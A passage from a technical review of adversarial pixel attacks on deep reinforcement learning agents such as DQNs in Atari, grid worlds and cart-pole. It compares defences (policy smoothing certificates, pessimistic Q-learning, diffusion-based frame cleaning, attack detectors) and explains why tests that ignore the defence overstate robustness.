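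For example, $D$ could replace both pixels of a two-pixel frame with their average. If the attacker's loss rises by 3 per unit of the network's first input pixel and falls by 1 per unit of the second, FGSM on the network alone brightens the first pixel by $\varepsilon$ and darkens the second by $\varepsilon$. The average stays the same, so the defence appears to block the attack completely. FGSM through $D$ brightens both pixels by $\varepsilon$ and raises the loss by $2\varepsilon$. FGSM would raise it by $4\varepsilon$ against an undefended agent, so the defence only halves the attack's effect.

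A fair test therefore computes the loss from the action of the complete agent. If $D$ is random, the attacker should average over many draws. If the agent keeps a memory, the attacker should be able to see it. If $D$ has no useful gradient, the attacker can search by trial and error or train an adversary against the complete agent.

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence for a DQN that drives on a simulated highway. The defence averages three versions of each observation: one with added random noise, one reconstructed by a small network, and one reduced to its main patterns of variation. FGSM cut the average reward from 30.6 to 5.9, and the defence raised it to 18.4. However, the attack used only the DQN's gradient. All three steps of the defence are easy to differentiate, so an attack on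 the whole agent would have taken little compute and could have lowered the reward further.

### Policy smoothing

In policy smoothing, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each new frame before choosing an action. Training also changes a little, because the network has to learn to play with noise. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) recommends using the same noise in training as in play.

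The noise makes it possible to guarantee a result for a whole game. Suppose that the smoothed agent wins with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks it. If the attacker's changes over the whole game have a total $\ell_2$ size of at most $B$, the agent still wins with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For $p=0.95$ the guarantee is 0.74 when $B=\sigma$ and 0.36 when $B=2\sigma$.

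The formula works for any yes-or-no outcome, so it also bounds the average score. Suppose an agent scores at least 1 point with probability 0.95 and the maximum of 2 points with probability 0.80, for an average of 1.75. At $B=\sigma$ the two probabilities can fall to 0.74 and 0.44, so the average stays above 1.17. This bound holds even if individual actions change. When a method certifies each action separately, a single uncertain action is enough to void the guarantee for the whole game or make it impractical to compute.

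An attacker who adapts over time complicates the proof. An attack on a single image shifts the centre of the noise distribution without changing its shape, and the guarantee depends only on the size of the shift. In a game, the agent's first action reveals something about the noise added to the first frame. If the paddle moves up unexpectedly, for example, the attacker can use that information to choose the next change. The second change then depends on the first frame's noise, so the noise over both frames no longer follows a shifted Gaussian.

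Kumar and colleagues proved that an adaptive attacker can't push the result below the bound. Even the strongest such attacker does no better than one who uses the whole budget on a single pixel of the first frame, which only shifts one Gaussian. They also constructed a one-step game in which an attack reaches the bound exactly, so any better guarantee would need assumptions about the game.

In a version of Pong that ends after one point, and in cart-pole, the guaranteed score was higher than an undefended agent's score under the paper's targeted attack. In a full game of Pong the guarantee was useless, because the formula allows for games in which one early change ruins every later reward, but rallies in Pong are nearly independent. An attacker who makes a perturbation of size $\sigma$ in each of 21 rallies needs a total budget of only $\sqrt{21}\,\sigma$, about $4.6\sigma$. With $p=0.95$,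 that budget lowers the guarantee to 0.002.

The guarantee also covers only attacks much weaker than those in the usual Atari tests. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by 1/255 has an $\ell_2$ size of 0.33, or 3.3 over 100 frames. A guarantee of at least 0.5 against this change, starting from $p=0.95$, would require $\sigma$ to be about 2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An agent could hardly win 95 per cent of its rallies with noise that strong.

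Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agent, replacing each Q-value in the attack with its average over 128 draws of the noise. The attack did far less damage than the guarantee allows, which could mean that the guarantee is loose or that the attack is weak. Since the agent acts on a single draw, an attack that maximised the share of draws leading to the target action would be a better test.

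### Certified scores for cautious agents

Smoothing guarantees usually concern the average score. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended them to a score that penalises risk:

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta R}\big],\qquad \beta<0$$

where $R$ is the return. An agent that scores 0 or 10 with equal probability has an average of 5, but at $\beta=-0.2$ its risk-adjusted score is only 2.8. An agent that always scores 5 keeps its 5.

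The bound comes from minimising over every distribution of game histories within a fixed distance of the unattacked one, which is a larger set than the possible attacks. This reduces to a problem with two variables, which was solved using sampled games. The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. That is safe for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ budgets tested, because the theorem of Kumar and colleagues already covers attackers who spread those budgets over time.

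Moderate risk aversion in training also raised the guarantees, even for the ordinary average score. On LunarLander, the bounds improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then worsened at −0.8. Behaviour in a machine-maintenance problem may explain both results. A cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a misread level of wear is less likely to change its decision, but an overcautious agent makes too many repairs. The experiments didn't include any Atari games.

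### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A pessimistic agent treats its observation as evidence about the true state. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, have the agent keep a belief $M$, the set of true states that fit everything it has seen and done. It then takes the action

$$\arg\max_a\;\min_{\bar s\in M}Q(\bar s,a)$$

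Imagine an agent that moves along a row of cells towards a drop. The attacker can shift the cell that the agent observes by one, and the agent observes cell 3. The invented Q-values are:

| True cell | Q(advance) | Q(wait) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | −10 | 3 |

An ordinary DQN uses the row for cell 3 and advances, although advancing is worth −10 if the agent is really in cell 4. Over all three cells, the worst case is −10 for advancing and 3 for waiting, so a pessimistic agent waits. Now suppose that, one step earlier, the agent could only have been in cell 1 or 2, and that it then advanced one cell. It must now be in cell 2 or 3, where the worst case for advancing is 5, so it advances without risking the −10.

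Sun and Zheng used the worst-case rule both to choose actions and to compute the values that the network learns. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* later separated these two uses. Its first test used a 5 by 5 grid with a limit of 1,000 steps and a reward of 10 for reaching the gold, −10 for hitting a bomb and −1 for every other step. The attacker could shift the observed position by one cell. Each row of the table averages 500 training runs. The "mixed" agents used the worst-case rule to choose actions under attack during training, but not to compute the values they learned.

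| Training | Rule in play | No attacker | Attackers trained against this rule | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Highest Q-value | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Worst case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Highest Q-value | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Mixed | Worst case | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Mixed | Highest Q-value | 7 | −564 | −950 |

The last column gives the lowest of 22 results for each run, one without an attacker and 21 with different learned attackers. By this measure, switching to the worst-case rule helped 90 per cent of the pessimistically trained agents and 76 per cent of the mixed ones. The study concludes that most of the protection comes from the rule used during play. The results in the second-to-last column are less clear, since the switch made the mixed agents slightly worse on average.

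Two further tests support the conclusion better. On a continuous version of the grid, an attacker tried 32 altered observations per step and kept the one that led the complete agent to the action with the lowest value in the true state. Switching to the worst-case rule raised the average score over five runs from −15.4 to 0.8 with pessimistic training and from −17.0 to 1.9 with mixed training. In cart-pole, an ordinary network that used the worst-case rule without retraining kept the maximum score of 500 under random noise and under a random search for harmful observations. With its usual rule, it scored 291 under the noise and 300 under the search.

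The choice of attack loss mattered here too. On the continuous grid, ten steps of untargeted PGD left the ordinary agent's score at 4.1, the same as without an attack, while the search lowered it to −20.8. Tested with PGD alone, the agent would have seemed to need no defence.

On the first grid, letting some of the learned attackers see the agent's belief lowered the pessimistic agent's average from −159 to −435, so tests without that access had made the defence look much better than it was. The learned attackers in the other two environments did not see the belief, so those results may also be too favourable.

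The rule also made the agent too cautious on the first grid. Even without an attacker, the belief usually contained three or four cells, some of them next to the bomb, and about 70 per cent of the pessimistically trained agent's games ran to the 1,000-step limit. By the averages in the table, this agent would outscore the ordinary one only if an attacker were present in more than about 80 per cent of games. Caution lowered the score only slightly on the continuous grid and not at all in cart-pole.

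The study suggests using the worst-case rule only when the belief is large or the two best actions have similar values. An attacker who knew these conditions could try to make one action look clearly best, so the combined rule would need its own test.

Choosing an action took 6.8 times as long as usual on the first grid, 2.3 times on the continuous grid and 34 times in cart-pole. The cart-pole agent checked two values for each of four measurements, or 16 combinations. Doing the same for an Atari input would require $2^{28{,}224}$ combinations. In the two continuous tasks, the agent also formed its belief using exact knowledge of how the environment works, which an Atari agent doesn't have.

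### Cleaning the frames

For Atari, Sun and Zheng reduce the problem by cleaning the frames. Pixel noise usually produces images that the game could never display. A diffusion model is trained to remove added noise from frames in small steps, and so learns what real frames look like. During play, the model turns the altered frame into a similar realistic one, and a pessimistically trained network chooses the action. The resulting agent, DP-DQN, scored 19.9 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway without an attack, compared with 21 and 34 for an ordinary DQN.

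*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* attacked DP-DQN on Freeway. The last two columns give the share of steps on which the agent's action changed.

| Attack | Score at 1/255 | Score at 15/255 | Changed at 1/255 | Changed at 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 30.0 | 29.0 | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| MinBest | 30.2 | 29.4 | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| PA-AD | 30.8 | 29.0 | 6.5% | 10.3% |

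An undefended DQN scores 0 on this game under PGD at 1/255, so the protection looks excellent. But PGD didn't change more actions when its budget was fifteen times larger. This could be because the cleaning removes almost any pixel noise, or because PGD followed the gradient of the network without the cleaning step. An attack that clearly included the diffusion model in its loss would show which explanation is right.

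On Pong, He and colleagues tested two other ways of cleaning frames: a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and a diffusion method called MimicDiffusion. Both worked well against FGSM and the attacks that use timing rules, but poorly against AdvRL-GAN and AAT, which use trained networks to generate their changes.

### Detecting altered frames

An agent can also try to detect attacks. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a model to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The agent computes its action probabilities for both the predicted and the observed frame, then adds up the absolute differences between them. If the total exceeds a threshold, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead of the observed one. For example, probabilities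 of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give a total of 1.4.

The detector was tested on DQNs in five Atari games, with half of the steps attacked at a budget of 0.003. It compared favourably with three detectors that examine one image at a time, and it could still spot an attack that had lasted 200 frames. However, the attacker was assumed not to know about the detector. An informed attacker could look for changes that keep the total difference in action probabilities below the threshold. For example, moving the probabilities from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to (0.37, 0.38, 0.25) changes the preferred action, but the absolute differences add up to only 0.06. If a DQN's Q-values are accurate, switching between nearly tied actions at a single step loses little expected return, although an attacker who plans ahead might still exploit such ties.

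Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, need no prediction model. They use the cross-entropy loss $J$ for the agent's preferred action on the frame it receives, and take a small step $\eta$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. The detector measures how far the loss departs from a straight line:

$$J(s+\eta)-J(s)-\nabla J(s)\cdot\eta$$

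One defence detects altered frames by measuring how the loss curves around each frame the agent receives. The loss should curve downwards less sharply around an altered frame, because the attack has already searched the neighbourhood of that one frame for a favourable point, whereas training adjusts the network to all frames together. If the measure averages −0.03 in ordinary play with a standard deviation of 0.01, a frame with a value of 0.01 is four standard deviations above the average and raises an alarm. Each check takes one gradient and two evaluations of the network.

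The detector worked on Atari games against six attacks, including FGSM and Carlini–Wagner. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also built several attacks to evade it and report that it remained effective, which makes their test fairer than the 2017 one. They set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary frames, which at 15 decisions per second means a false alarm about every seven seconds. The agent therefore needs a safe way to continue after an alarm.

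### Changes that alter what a scene shows

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* also tested realistic images that misrepresent the situation, for example by removing a pedestrian from a road. The attack leads the agent to take actions with lower value in the true state. The study assumes the attacker knows the policy and all its defences. When the attack altered every frame of Pong, DP-DQN scored −20.6 and DMBP, which uses a diffusion model and recent history to reconstruct the true frame, scored −14.0. In Freeway they scored 21.8 and 22.0, compared with 34.1 for an unattacked DQN.

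Cleaning fails against this attack because the altered frame already looks like a real one, so the diffusion model has little to remove. In a second version of the attack, the altered frames also formed a consistent sequence. DP-DQN's Freeway score then fell to 10.6, below the 19.4 of SA-DQN, which doesn't clean its frames.

These results don't contradict guarantees that hold within $\varepsilon$, but they show that the size of a pixel change is a poor measure of how much it alters a frame's meaning. Turning a four-pixel object from white to black removes it from the scene with an $\ell_2$ change of only 2, while changing all 7,056 pixels of a frame by 15/255 gives an $\ell_2$ change of 4.9 and leaves every object in place. This is also a problem for a pessimistic agent that assumes the true state lies within $\varepsilon$ of the observation. When that assumption is false, the agent's belief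 may exclude the true state, and it may prepare for the wrong worst case.

If the false frames are realistic and perfectly consistent with one another, the agent cannot recover the true state from those frames alone. It would need independent information, such as a second sensor or a single unaltered frame. An attack that stays closer to the true frames is easier to detect in principle, because an object that suddenly vanishes is inconsistent with the preceding frames. DP-DQN and DMBP both use recent frames, but agents defended by them still lost about a third of the normal Freeway score under this kind of attack.
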